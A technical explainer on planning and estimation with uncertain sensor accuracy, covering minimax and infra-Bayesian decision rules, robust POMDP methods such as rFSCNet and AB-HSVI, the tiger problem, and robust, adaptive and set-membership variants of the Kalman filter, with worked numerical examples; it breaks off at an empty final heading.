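A set of probability distributions is rectangular if it contains every distribution that takes the probabilities of the readings from one member and the beliefs after each reading from any member, possibly a different one for each reading. Grünwald and Halpern prove that with a rectangular set, every policy that is minimax step by step is also minimax as a whole. If every member gives every reading a positive probability, every policy that is minimax as a whole is also minimax step by step.

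The detector's set is not rectangular, because the lowest belief in an obstacle after "blocked" comes from an accuracy of 0.3, the lowest after "clear" comes from an accuracy of 0.9, and no single detector has both. Making the set rectangular means adding such combinations. The chance of an obstacle before any reading is then no longer exactly 0.5. Since the two readings are equally likely, it can be as low as 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2 and as high as 0.8. The detour's worst-case gain before any reading falls to −0.5, so the robot refuses the detour from the start.

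That robot is consistent, but it gives up a sure expected gain of 0.1 minutes. It also no longer uses the only fact the designer knew exactly, that half the crossings are blocked. Enlarging the set seems a poor choice for a faulty detector, but a reasonable one if an opponent can tamper with the situation after seeing each reading.

### Carrying an offset

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning and decision-making with sets of probabilities that Kosoy and a co-author began to publish in 2020. Its motivation is that the real environment may be too complex for any model on an agent's list to describe it fully. Like other minimax methods, it judges a plan by its worst expected value over a set. What it adds to each probability distribution μ is a scale λ and an *offset* *b*, so that a plan with return *f* has the value

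$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

At the start, λ is 1 and *b* is 0. When a reading arrives, the agent keeps the part of μ in which that reading occurs. It then adds to the offset *b* the expected return of its plan in the cases where another reading occurs.

Suppose the robot plans to take the detour whatever it sees, and "blocked" arrives. For a detector with accuracy *a*, the offset is the gain from the cases in which "clear" would have arrived, 0.55 − *a*. The robot compares

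$$\text{detour: } (a - 0.45) + (0.55 - a) = 0.1 \qquad\qquad \text{refuse: } 0 + (0.55 - a)$$

The detour is worth 0.1 at every accuracy, while refusing could be worth as little as −0.35. The robot keeps to its plan without having to bind itself. (The theory also rescales the results, which doesn't affect which action is better.)

However, the offset depends on what the robot would have done after the other reading. If it had planned to refuse the detour after "clear", the offset would be zero, and refusing after "blocked" would also be better. So the robot must still find a good complete policy at the start, and it must keep track, for each model in the set, of the value of events that did not happen. A reviewer who looks only at the robot's current belief can't tell why it acts as it does.

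*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026) presents what Aryal, Azam and colleagues describe as the first working agent of this kind. They tested it on *bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. With a single distribution in its set, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory requires. In another test, each arm's chance of paying out could change at every step, within 0.3–0.7 for the first arm and 0.4–0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm. The Bayesian agents in the comparison had priors concentrated on corners of the allowed range, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. In Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills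 a box according to the choice it expects, the infra-Bayesian agent knew the predictor's accuracy and chose the best policy throughout.

In the most informative test, one arm paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the better-paying arm also had a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. The table gives results for Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is the expected reward an agent lost by not following the best policy for the true world.

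| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the damage that a badly wrong prior caused, but it did no better than a Bayesian agent with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times higher. Higher regret in such worlds is a known drawback of minimax.

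None of the tests involved planning over several steps. An action brought a reward but never changed the situation the agent faced next, and the agent handled only small sets of hypotheses with a finite number of outcomes. Aryal and colleagues name multi-step problems as future work. The offset's main advantage is that it keeps an agent to its plan as readings arrive, which has been proven in theory but not yet seriously tested.

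### A game against nature

To plan over many steps, a designer needs a model of how the situation changes as well as a model of the sensor. A POMDP supplies both. It consists of

- a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A* and a set of readings *Z*
- the probability *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′
- the sensor model *O*(*z* | *s*), which is the probability of reading *z* in state *s*
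- the loss *L*(*s*, *a*) from each action in each state
- a starting belief *b*₀, which gives each state a probability.

After an action *a* and a reading *z*, the system revises its belief *b* by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(z \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(z \mid b, a)}$$

The sum predicts where the action has led, and the rest works as it does for a single reading. The belief holds everything in the history that matters for future decisions, so a policy can map beliefs to actions. The best policy has the lowest expected total loss over the *K* steps of the task. If the task has no fixed end, the designer multiplies losses at step *t* by γᵗ, with γ below 1, to keep the total finite.

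In a *robust POMDP*, the probabilities in *T* and *O* depend on a parameter *u* that is known only to lie in an uncertainty set 𝒰. For the robot's original detector, *u* is the miss rate and 𝒰 runs from 0.05 to 0.30. The standard way to define a worst case over time is to imagine a second player, called *nature*, who chooses *u*. If π is the system's policy and θ is nature's, the system looks for

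$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} L(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; \pi, \theta\right]$$

The formula is incomplete until the designer decides what nature may do. Bovy and colleagues show that the answer depends on when nature's choices become final and who moves first at each step of the game.

Fixed error means that *u* stays the same at every step, whereas varying error lets it change between steps, which can make the worst case worse when the state is hidden. Varying error makes the worst case no worse if the system can see the true state and the bounds are separate for each state and action. Such a system needs no memory because its best action depends only on the current state, so the most damaging error in that state is the same at every visit.

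In the detour example, the best policy can change as well as the value. Suppose the detector is either intact, with an accuracy of 0.9, or damaged, with an accuracy of 0.3. Before the crossing, the robot passes its own charging dock, a known obstacle. If the detector reports the dock, the robot takes the detour if it then reports "blocked" at the crossing, but if the detector misses the dock, the robot takes the detour after a report of "clear".

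With fixed error, this policy has an expected gain of 0.37 if the detector is intact and 0.13 if it is damaged, both better than the 0.1 from always taking the detour. With varying error, the detector may have an accuracy of 0.9 at the dock and 0.3 at the crossing, which lowers the expected gain to −0.11. The robot should then ignore both readings and always take the detour. If a loose cable makes the accuracy vary, a designer who assumes fixed error will choose a policy that is worse than having no detector.

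Bovy and colleagues show that the order of moves matters, using a small problem in which one unknown probability *p* affects two actions in opposite ways. If nature sees the action before choosing *p*, it can choose 0.1 against one action and 0.9 against the other, and the system is guaranteed a reward of only 30. If nature has to choose first, its best choice is 0.5, and the system can guarantee itself 150. This gap arises even though the state isn't hidden. For sensors, the right order depends largely on the cause of the error. Fog doesn't respond to a robot's actions, so nature should move first. A person jamming the sensor may well watch the robot before acting, in which case nature should move second.

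In a task with a fixed number of steps, it doesn't matter which side chooses its whole policy first, although the order of moves within a step does matter. Bovy and colleagues prove that such a game has a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. This also guarantees that the system has a best policy. They leave open whether the same is true of discounted tasks that never end.

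### The tiger problem

A standard small example shows how much the range of a sensor's accuracy can affect a plan. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger equally likely to be behind either one. Opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100, and opening the other brings a reward of 10. The agent can also listen, for a penalty of 1, and will hear the tiger behind one of the doors. In the usual version, it hears the tiger behind the correct door 85% of the time. Suppose the designer knows only that the accuracy is between 75% and 85% and that errors are independent.

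| Sounds heard, all from the same side | Value of opening the other door, 85% accuracy | Value at 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.5 | −17.5 |
| 2 | +6.7 | −1.0 |
| 3 | +9.4 | +6.1 |

After two agreeing sounds, the chance that the tiger is behind the door they indicate is 97% at the higher accuracy and 90% at the lower one. The penalty for finding the tiger is ten times the reward for finding the prize, so 90% isn't enough to justify opening the other door. Leaving out the penalty for listening, opening it breaks even at an accuracy of about 76%, so it loses on average in only a small part of the range. A third agreeing sound makes opening worthwhile throughout the range. At 75% accuracy, the third sound agrees seven times out of ten, and otherwise the agent is back to a lead of one sound.

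Looking at one decision at a time doesn't answer the planner's question, which is how long to go on listening. Suppose the agent opens a door once the sounds from one side outnumber those from the other by a set lead. With the cost of listening included, the expected values are:

| Lead required | Value at 85% accuracy | Value at 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | −4.2 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
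| 5 | 2.8 | −0.4 |

A designer who assumed 85% accuracy would choose a lead of 3. The minimax choice is 4, which guarantees 0.9 but gives up about 1 relative to a lead of 3 if the accuracy is 85%. Minimax regret also gives 3, because the largest shortfall for a lead of 3 is about 0.35, compared with 0.97 for a lead of 4. The choice between 3 and 4 matters little, but a lead of 2 is much more dangerous because it does fairly well at 85% and badly at 75%.

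Here the worst case is the same whether the accuracy is fixed or varying, because the lowest accuracy is the worst one for these policies at every sound. The robot at its charging dock was different because one of the detector's possible accuracies was above 50% and the other below. A designer may be able to save a good deal of computation by checking whether one end of the range is always the worst.

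### What the solution methods assume

The tiger problem has two states and can be solved by hand. Larger problems require algorithms, and each algorithm assumes its own rules for the game with nature.

Takayuki Osogami's robust value iteration, published in 2015, works backwards from the last step. In outline, the lowest loss that the system can guarantee from belief *b* at step *t* is

$$V_t(b) = \min_{a} \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \Big[ L(b, a) + \sum_{z} P_u(z \mid b, a)\, V_{t+1}(b'_{a,z,u}) \Big]$$

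where *b*′ is the belief after action *a* and reading *z* under the model *u*. The assumptions are visible in the formula. The maximum comes after the minimum, so nature sees the action before it chooses, and it chooses again at every step. The calculation has to cover the whole space of beliefs, which restricts it to problems with few states.

Soroush Saghafian's method (2018) weights the worst and best cases, much as the Hurwicz rule does, instead of planning for the worst case alone. According to Bovy and colleagues, Saghafian defines the problem with one fixed but unknown model, but the algorithm solves a version in which the model can change at every step. Hideaki Nakao and colleagues (2021) bound the averages and similar summary figures, or *moments*, of the unknown probabilities. They also assume that the system learns after each step which probabilities applied. This makes the policy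 less cautious, but a robot could rarely find out its detector's latest miss rate.

Another group of methods limits the system's memory instead of planning over the full space of beliefs. A *finite-state controller* has a fixed number of memory nodes, a rule for choosing an action at each node, and a rule for moving to another node after each reading. The policy of waiting for a lead of 4 in the tiger problem is a controller with nine nodes, one for each lead from 4 on the left to 4 on the right. There is a good theoretical reason to limit memory, because no algorithm can find the best policy for every POMDP when the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost with no deadline, even if all the probabilities are known. Suilen and colleagues (2020) computed robust controllers by convex optimisation, and Murat Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) did so by solving a sequence of simpler convex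 problems. In both methods, the designer must fix the number of nodes and how they connect in advance.

Bovy and colleagues classify these methods as follows:

| Method | Error | Who moves first at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Osogami | varying | system |
| Saghafian | varying, in the algorithm | system |
| Nakao and colleagues | varying | system |
| Suilen and colleagues | fixed | nature |
| Cubuktepe and colleagues | fixed | nature |

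All five therefore fall into one of two combinations. A sensor whose error varies with the weather but doesn't respond to the robot's actions matches neither. Osogami's method would still give this robot a valid guarantee, because it lets nature do more than the weather can, but the robot may be more cautious than it needs to be. Saghafian's method gives no worst-case guarantee, because it also counts the best case. Nakao and colleagues' method relies on the robot learning what nature chose.

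### Planning against one bad model at a time

Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, avoid fixing the controller's structure in advance. Their algorithm, rFSCNet, repeats five steps:

1. Take one model from the uncertainty set and compute a quick approximate policy for it.
2. Simulate this policy, and train a recurrent neural network (a network that carries an internal memory from one step to the next) to imitate it.
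3. Group similar memory states of the network into a small number of nodes, which gives a finite-state controller.
4. Calculate the controller's worst expected cost over the whole uncertainty set.
5. Find a single model in the set that is especially bad for this controller, and return to step 1 with that model.

The algorithm keeps the best controller it has found. Because it uses a neural network, each round isn't guaranteed to improve on the last. A designer doesn't have to trust the network, though, because step 4 evaluates the extracted controller itself and gives a bound that holds for every model in the set. The bound is cautious because the calculation lets nature vary its choices with time and with the controller's memory. Step 5 returns to a single fixed model so that the next round has an ordinary POMDP to solve.

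Galesloot and colleagues tested their algorithm on four problems, the largest with more than 13,000 states. In one, an aircraft has to avoid an intruder. The probability that the pilot responds and the probability that the intruder changes direction each lie between 0.6 and 0.8. In the other three, an agent moves on a grid among adversaries, and each move has a 10–40% chance of carrying it further than intended. The researchers ran the algorithm 20 times on each problem and compared it with the method of Cubuktepe and colleagues. The table gives worst-case expected costs for two of the problems. The lower bound is the cost if the agent could see the true state.

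| Problem | Lower bound | rFSCNet, median, up to 9 nodes | Cubuktepe and colleagues, 3 nodes | Cubuktepe and colleagues, 9 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.2 | 103.3 | 116.0 | 116.6 |
| Evade | 31.2 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 39.8 |

The improvement is about 11% for the aircraft and very small for Evade. The older method with three nodes was best on one grid problem, Intercept. With nine nodes it did worse than rFSCNet on all four problems, probably because the extra memory gave its optimiser more places to get stuck.

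The comparison with simpler training was also mixed. On the aircraft and Intercept problems, rFSCNet beat agents trained on one fixed model or on models drawn at random from the set. On Evade, ignoring the uncertainty did about as well as rFSCNet. On Avoid, an agent trained at the upper limits of the intervals did slightly better than rFSCNet, but training at the lower limits gave very poor results. A designer can't know in advance which of these simpler methods will work.

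Two limits matter for sensors. First, the quick policies in step 1 usually came from a method that assumes the agent will know the true state after its next action. An agent trained on them has little incentive to take a closer look, and Intercept, the problem where rFSCNet did worst against the older method, depends on gathering information. Second, the benchmarks tested uncertainty about pilots and movements, not detectors' error rates, so they don't show how well the algorithm performs when the sensor is the main source of uncertainty. In principle this makes no difference, because a designer can include the latest reading in the state, and the sensor's error rate then becomes a transition probability like any other.

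### Choosing from a short list of models

Sometimes the designer has a few candidate models and no reason to allow anything in between, as with the detector that is either intact or damaged. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. The models share the same states, actions and readings but may differ in everything else. One model is true throughout, and the aim is to find a single policy with the best worst-case performance across the models. Methods that assume the error can vary over time would be too cautious here, because they guard against a detector that switches between intact and damaged.

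The method adds the name of the true model to the hidden state. In the tiger problem with an accuracy of either 75% or 85%, the hidden state would then have four values, one for each combination of door and accuracy. The sensor's reliability becomes one more fact the agent can't see, and ordinary belief updating will gradually reveal it. Only the starting belief is missing, since nobody has given the candidate models any probabilities. The algorithm, AB-HSVI, finds the worst one:

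1. It calculates rough upper and lower bounds on what the agent can achieve from each starting belief.
2. It solves a linear program to find the starting belief at which the lower bound is worst.
3. It searches forward from that belief through possible actions and readings, and uses the results to tighten the bounds.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the bounds at the worst starting belief are close enough together.

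A second linear program then gives the policy, which may choose at random between several plans at the start. In practice, this commits the agent to a whole policy. Once the worst starting belief is fixed, the agent updates it like any other probability distribution. This avoids the minimax planner's contradiction as long as nobody recalculates the worst case partway through.

Even small problems can take a long time to solve. Bovy and colleagues allowed one hour for each problem. In their first benchmark, experts disagree about the right model for protecting an endangered bird. With three states, three actions and three experts, the algorithm took 85 seconds when the experts disagreed only about the observations and 34 minutes when they also disagreed about the transitions. With four states, no version finished within the hour. But these cases were deliberately hard. Of 100 randomly generated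 problems of the smaller size in which the experts disagreed about transitions, 65 took less than 30 seconds.

The second benchmark is RockSample, in which a robot on a grid looks for valuable rocks. When one of two rocks was valuable and both were near the start, the algorithm solved a 7 × 7 grid with 99 states in 21 minutes. With a third rock, and so a third candidate model, it ran out of time. With the rocks far from the start, even a 5 × 5 grid was too large. On a 3 × 3 grid, solving the robust problem took about twice as long as solving each candidate separately when there were two candidates, 18 times as long with three and 65 times as long with four.

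Planning was easier when only the sensor was uncertain. Of seven bird problems, the algorithm finished five within the hour when the models differed in their observations, two when they differed in their transitions, and one when they differed in both. In RockSample, the robust plan's guaranteed reward was close to what the agent could have earned by knowing the true model, and far better than the result of planning for the wrong one.

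A robot with a small map and two or three plausible detector models could plan this way today, but a delivery round through a city has far too many states. For a problem that large, a designer may have to plan with a nominal model, or with the worst end of the range if one end is clearly worse, and then measure how much sensor error the finished policy can tolerate.

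## Tracking a quantity when the noise level is uncertain

A robot that shares a path with cyclists has to know how far away they are. That distance changes between readings, and the designer knows the typical size of the robot's rangefinder error only within limits. A POMDP can describe this problem too, but engineers usually split it into two parts. A *filter* updates an estimate of the changing quantity with each new measurement, and a planner uses the estimate to choose actions.

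Rudolf Kalman published the best-known filter in 1960. Its standard form assumes that the designer knows the noise level, so most of the methods below try to adapt it for cases where that assumption fails.

### The Kalman filter in one dimension

The filter stores an estimate *x̂* of the distance and a variance *P*, which is the expected squared error of that estimate. It processes each new reading *z* in three steps.

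**Prediction.** The filter moves the estimate forward in time. If the designer's model of motion implies a change of *u* metres before the next reading, then

$$x^- = \hat{x} + u, \qquad P^- = P + Q$$

*Q* is the variance of the *process noise*, meaning movement that the model doesn't predict, such as a cyclist braking.

**Gain.** The filter calculates how much weight to give the new reading:

$$K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + R}$$

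*R* is the variance of the sensor's noise. The gain, which is the weight given to a reading, is lower when the sensor is noisier and higher when the prediction is more uncertain.

**Correction.** The estimate moves part of the way towards the reading:

$$\hat{x} = x^- + K(z - x^-), \qquad P = (1-K)P^-$$

The difference between the reading and the prediction, *z* − *x*⁻, is called the *innovation*. Suppose the predicted distance is 10 m, the rangefinder reads 12 m, and *P*⁻ and *R* are both 1 m². The gain is then 0.5, so the new estimate is 11 m, with a variance of 0.5 m².

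Liu (2026), in *A Robust State Filter Against Unmodeled Process And Measurement Noise*, lists the Kalman filter's assumptions: linear models of motion and measurement, Gaussian noise, and correct values of *Q* and *R*. The noise must also be independent from one step to the next. When all these conditions hold, no other estimator has a lower mean squared error. For curved relationships, the extended Kalman filter replaces the curve with a straight line near the current estimate, while sigma-point filters, of which the unscented filter is the most popular, pass a few sample points through the curve.

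### Three gains for one correction

Suppose the designer knows only that *R* lies between 0.25 and 4, which means that the rangefinder's standard deviation is between 0.5 m and 2 m. The prediction still has a variance of 1. After a correction with gain *K*, the remaining error consists of 1 − *K* times the prediction's error and *K* times the sensor's error. If the two are independent, the variance of the result is

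$$(1-K)^2 + K^2R$$

| Gain | How the designer arrives at it | Error variance at *R* = 0.25 | Error variance at *R* = 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Kalman gain for *R* = 0.25 | 0.20 | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| 0.2 | minimax | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | minimax regret | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Without the sensor, the error variance would be 1. A designer who wrongly assumes the low noise level therefore gets an estimate much worse than the prediction alone. The filter's reported variance would still be 0.20, because its formula for *P* uses the assumed *R* and not the errors that actually occur. A robot that keeps a margin of two standard deviations would then leave 0.9 m when it needed 3.2 m.

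The minimax gain of 0.2 makes the sensor useful at every noise level in the range, but with a good rangefinder its error variance is more than three times the lowest possible value. The minimax regret gain of 0.4 gives an error variance 0.20 above the lowest possible value at both ends of the range, and at *R* = 4 the estimate is no better than it would be without the sensor. With this gain, the designer should calculate any safety margin from the worst-case variance of 1.00, not the filter's own variance of 0.60.

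The midpoint of the range, *R* = 2.125, is a reasonable compromise here. It gives a gain of 0.32 and error variances of 0.49 and 0.87.

### Planning for the largest noise level

Minimax is easy to apply here because the error variance rises with *R* for every gain above zero. The worst case is therefore always *R* = 4, and the minimax gain is the ordinary Kalman gain for that value.

The same reasoning covers a long series of readings. Whatever gains the designer picks, the final error is a weighted sum of the starting error, the unexpected movements and the sensor errors. If these are all independent, the variance of the final error is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight. Squared weights are never negative, so raising any *R* or *Q* cannot reduce the total. An ordinary Kalman filter set to the largest *R* and *Q* in their ranges is therefore minimax, and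 its reported variance is an upper limit on the true one. This is true whether the noise level is fixed or varying.

The argument fails when the noise is correlated over time, because the variance of the sum also includes a term for each pair of errors. Suppose the cyclist stays at a constant distance and the rangefinder makes the same error in 16 readings in a row. With *R* set to 4, the filter treats the readings as independent, gives them a combined weight of 0.8, and reports a variance of 0.20. If the repeated error has a variance of 4, the true variance of the estimate is 2.60, as in the first row of the table. Even if the error's variance is only 1, well inside the range, the true variance of the estimate is 0.68.

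The designer would have to set *R* to 64 to get the right answer for 16 copies of one error, and higher still for a longer run. A better remedy is to have the filter estimate the persistent error as another hidden quantity, as long as some other information can separate it from the distance.

### Bounding the error without noise statistics

H-infinity filters do without probabilities altogether. Kjellqvist (2023), in *Minimax Performance Limits for Multiple-Model Estimation*, gives the motivation: noise statistics are often unknown, and many popular methods are sensitive to errors in them. The designer instead looks for a filter that limits the ratio between the estimation error and the disturbances that caused it. For a single correction with prediction error *e*₀ and sensor error *v*, the requirement is

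$$(\text{error after correction})^2 \le \gamma^2 \left( e_0^2 + \frac{v^2}{R} \right) \quad \text{for every } e_0 \text{ and } v$$

A smaller γ is a stronger guarantee. For a given gain *K*, the smallest possible γ² is (1 − *K*)² + *K*²*R*, the same expression as before, except that *R* is now a weight the designer assigns to sensor errors, not a variance. The best gain for a single correction is still the Kalman gain.

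The guarantee relies on a correct model of motion, and it limits only a ratio, so if the sensor is wrong by 20 m, the estimate may be wrong by many metres without violating the bound. Over many readings, the filter also guards against errors that arrive in the most damaging order, which rarely happens with random noise. If the filter's errors in ordinary use are clearly larger than a Kalman filter's, that suggests the method doesn't suit the task.

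The approach extends to systems with several candidate models. In *Minimax Adaptive Estimation for Finite Sets of Linear Systems* (2021), the estimator runs one Kalman filter for each candidate and adds up each filter's prediction errors. It then combines the filters' estimates in a weighted average that minimises the worst case. This could suit a robot whose speed sensor has one of two possible scale factors. Kjellqvist derives upper and lower limits on the best γ that any estimator can achieve for a given set of candidates, so a designer can check whether a required accuracy is attainable.

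### A ball of noise distributions

Distributionally robust filters keep a nominal noise distribution and add a distance ball around it, as a designer might do for any sensor model. The filter looks for the estimate that minimises the worst mean squared error over the ball:

$$\min_{g} \max_{P \,:\, D(P, P_0) \le r} \mathbb{E}_P\big[(x - g(z))^2\big]$$

Here *g* is the rule that turns readings into an estimate, *P*₀ is the nominal distribution and *r* is the radius.

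*Residual-Aware Distributionally Robust EKF* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a Wasserstein distance based on squared differences. When the nominal distribution is Gaussian and the models are linear, the worst distribution in the ball is also Gaussian. The filter can therefore solve a convex optimisation problem at each step to find the worst variances, then use them in an ordinary Kalman correction.

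For two Gaussian distributions with the same mean, the distance is the difference between their standard deviations. In the rangefinder example, a ball of radius 0.75 m around a nominal standard deviation of 1.25 m therefore reaches from 0.5 m to 2 m, the designer's original range. If only the sensor noise is uncertain, the worst case is again 2 m and the gain is again 0.2. Jang and colleagues put process noise and sensor noise in one ball, so the worst case may include a correlation between the two. They still assume that the noise is independent over time.

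The designer must choose the radius. Jang and colleagues mention *bootstrap* methods, which use resampled data to estimate how far the nominal distribution may be from the true one. In their experiments, they instead picked the radius with the lowest average squared error in validation runs. At every step, they then enlarged it to cover the error from replacing curves with straight lines, which they bounded using a limit on how sharply the curves bend. Actual errors will exceed the filter's stated bound if the radius is too small, and the filter will do worse than an ordinary one on new data if it is too large.

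Other filters in this family use divergences related to Kullback–Leibler. Mattia Zorzi's *Robust Kalman Filtering under Model Perturbations* (2015) derives a whole family of them and shows that each has the same steps as the Kalman filter except for a distortion of the error variance. Yi and Zorzi (2026), in *A robust approach to sigma point Kalman filtering*, allow for errors in the sensor model only. Their filter makes the nominal correction, then increases the variance from *P* to

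$$\tilde{P} = \frac{1}{1/P - \theta}$$

where the radius determines θ. A radius of 0.05, for example, increases the variance by about 52%.

A higher variance after one correction means a higher gain at the next, so the filter gives more weight to later readings than an ordinary Kalman filter would. The classic H-infinity filter has an update of the same form. Planning for the largest *R* lowers the gain instead. A designer mainly worried that the rangefinder is noisier than its data sheet indicates should raise *R* first, because this kind of filter mainly protects against a prediction that is worse than it seems.

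### Readings that are wildly wrong

A rangefinder may usually be accurate to within a metre but occasionally be off by ten. Walsh (2024) points out in *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* that a Gaussian distribution has only 0.3% of its probability more than three standard deviations from the mean. A filter that assumes Gaussian noise therefore corrects its estimate far too much when a reading is off by ten metres.

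Suppose the prediction is 10 m, *P*⁻ and *R* are both 1, and the rangefinder reads 16 m. The ordinary filter moves its estimate to 13 m, while outlier-resistant filters move it less.

The oldest approach comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who in 1964 solved a minimax problem for the contamination model, in which a fraction ε of the errors may come from any symmetric distribution and the rest are Gaussian. For repeated measurements of one fixed quantity, the estimator with the smallest worst-case variance in large samples treats small errors as usual but limits the influence of large ones. If ε is 10%, the limit is about 1.14 standard deviations. A filter built on Huber's idea would treat the 6 m innovation, which has a standard deviation of 1.41 m, as 1.6 m and move the estimate to 10.8 m. Huber's proof requires symmetric errors and doesn't automatically apply to a moving quantity.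 Reflected signals usually make a distance look too long, never too short, and limiting their influence reduces the resulting bias but doesn't remove it.

Another approach reduces the weight of a reading smoothly as its innovation grows. In the one-dimensional case, the rule Liu uses amounts to replacing *R* with

$$R\left(1 + \frac{(z-x^-)^2}{c^2R}\right)$$

where the designer chooses *c*. With *c* = 2, the reading of 16 m gets an effective variance of 10 and moves the estimate only to 10.5 m.

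Walsh uses a different noise model, in which the noise variance is random and changes with every reading. This makes the error distribution *heavy-tailed*, meaning that large errors are much more common than under a Gaussian. The filter makes a Kalman correction, re-estimates the noise variance from the remaining gap between reading and estimate, and repeats both steps until the estimate converges. The designer sets the distribution by choosing a level that a reading's noise variance should rarely exceed and the probability that it does. In Walsh's simulated tracking task, the ordinary noise variance is 100, and a variance above 10,000 has a 1% chance. With these settings, a reading 10 units from the estimate gets an effective variance of about 75, and a reading 100 units away gets about 2,550. The filter also adds a term to its reported variance because it can't observe the noise level directly.

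Walsh compared this filter with the ordinary Kalman filter and three other outlier-resistant filters. When there were outliers, all four outlier-resistant filters did better than the ordinary one, and Walsh's was the most consistent. In the runs with purely Gaussian noise, Walsh gave the ordinary filter the correct variance, which made it the best possible filter.

All these methods treat a surprising reading as a probable sensor error. If the distance really has changed by 6 m, perhaps because the nearest cyclist turned off and the next one is further away, the filter's estimate will be slow to change. Liu notes this drawback and proposes a filter that can also increase the process noise, but shows its performance only in plots of one simulated example. A long run of innovations with the same sign suggests that the filter is discounting a real change.

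### Estimating the noise level during use

Adaptive filters estimate *R* from recent readings instead of protecting against a range of values for it. If the filter's settings are correct, the innovations have a variance of *P*⁻ + *R*, so a designer can compare that sum with the innovations' observed variance.

The innovation variance is the sum of *P*⁻ and *R*, so measuring it gives one equation with two unknowns. Suppose the predicted variance is 2, with *P*⁻ = 1 and *R* = 1, but the observed variance is 5. A filter that adjusts only *R* will raise it to 4 and lower the gain to 0.2. That is right if rain has made the rangefinder noisier, but the cyclist may instead have started to swerve, making the true values *P*⁻ = 4 and *R* = 1. The gain should then be 0.8, for an error variance of 0.80. With a gain of 0.2, the error variance is 2.60, but the filter calculates it as 0.80. The filter's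 estimate follows the cyclist too slowly, which makes the next innovations larger still and may raise *R* again.

The timing of the errors can separate the two causes. Real movement lasts, whereas an independent sensor error disappears at the next reading. If the distance drifts at random and both noise levels are constant, the differences between successive readings, *dₜ* = *zₜ* − *zₜ*₋₁, satisfy

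$$\text{Var}(d_t) = Q + 2R, \qquad \text{Cov}(d_t, d_{t+1}) = -R$$

If the variance is 3, a covariance of −1 means that *Q* and *R* are both 1, while a covariance of −0.25 means that *R* is 0.25 and *Q* is 2.5.

This method again depends on independent sensor errors. If the rangefinder's error drifts slowly, it looks just like movement, and the filter will assign it to *Q* and give the sensor too much weight. The estimate also needs time. Even if the innovations are independent and Gaussian, 50 of them determine the variance only to within about 40% at 95% confidence. If fog arrives within ten readings, the filter will still be using a noise level from clear air. A designer can reduce this risk by keeping the estimated *R* inside the original range, and by checking whether the estimate rises whenever the target turns or brakes, which would suggest that the filter is counting movement as noise.

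### Hard limits instead of probabilities

*Set-membership* filters assume only that each error stays within a fixed limit. The filter keeps every value that is consistent with all the readings so far. Suppose the rangefinder is never wrong by more than 2 m and the cyclist's distance is constant:

| Reading | Values it allows | Values still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ± 2 | 8–12 | 8–12 |
| 13 ± 2 | 11–15 | 11–12 |
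| 15 ± 2 | 13–17 | none |

After two readings, the distance must be between 11 m and 12 m. If the filter has to report a single number, the midpoint of 11.5 m has the smallest worst-case error. The third reading contradicts the other two, so at least one of the limits was wrong.

The contradiction doesn't prove which assumption is wrong. If the distance can change by up to 1 m between readings, the filter must widen its interval by 1 m on each side before each new reading. The same three readings then leave 8–12, 11–13 and 13–14, with no contradiction, so the faulty assumption may have been that the cyclist's distance was constant. The limits can also be wrong without producing a contradiction. If the true distance was 12.5 m all along, the first reading was off by 2.5 m, more than the limits allow, and the filter had ruled out the true distance after the second reading, before any contradiction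 appeared.

A great advantage of the method is that it needs no assumption about how errors are related. Sixteen copies of the reading 10 ± 2 leave the interval at 8–12, whereas the Kalman filter's estimated uncertainty would shrink with each copy.

However, many sensors have no hard limit on their error. If the noise is Gaussian and the designer sets the limit at three standard deviations, a sensor that takes ten readings a second will exceed it about twice a minute. A wider limit makes this rarer but also makes the intervals less informative. The designer can instead allow for a certain number of bad readings. If at most one of the three readings above is wrong and the distance is constant, the distance must be either 11–12 m or 13–15 m.

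When a filter tracks several quantities at once, the set of possible values soon has too many corners to store, so filters usually enclose it in a simpler shape such as a box or an ellipsoid. *A Fast Distributed Data-Assimilation Algorithm for Divergence-Free Advection* (2017) uses a related method, for errors that are "uncertain but bounded", to estimate quantities carried along by a flow. Its minimax filter is structured much like the Kalman filter, and no other estimate, linear or nonlinear, has a smaller worst-case mean squared error under the stated bounds.

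### Robust and ordinary filters in simulation

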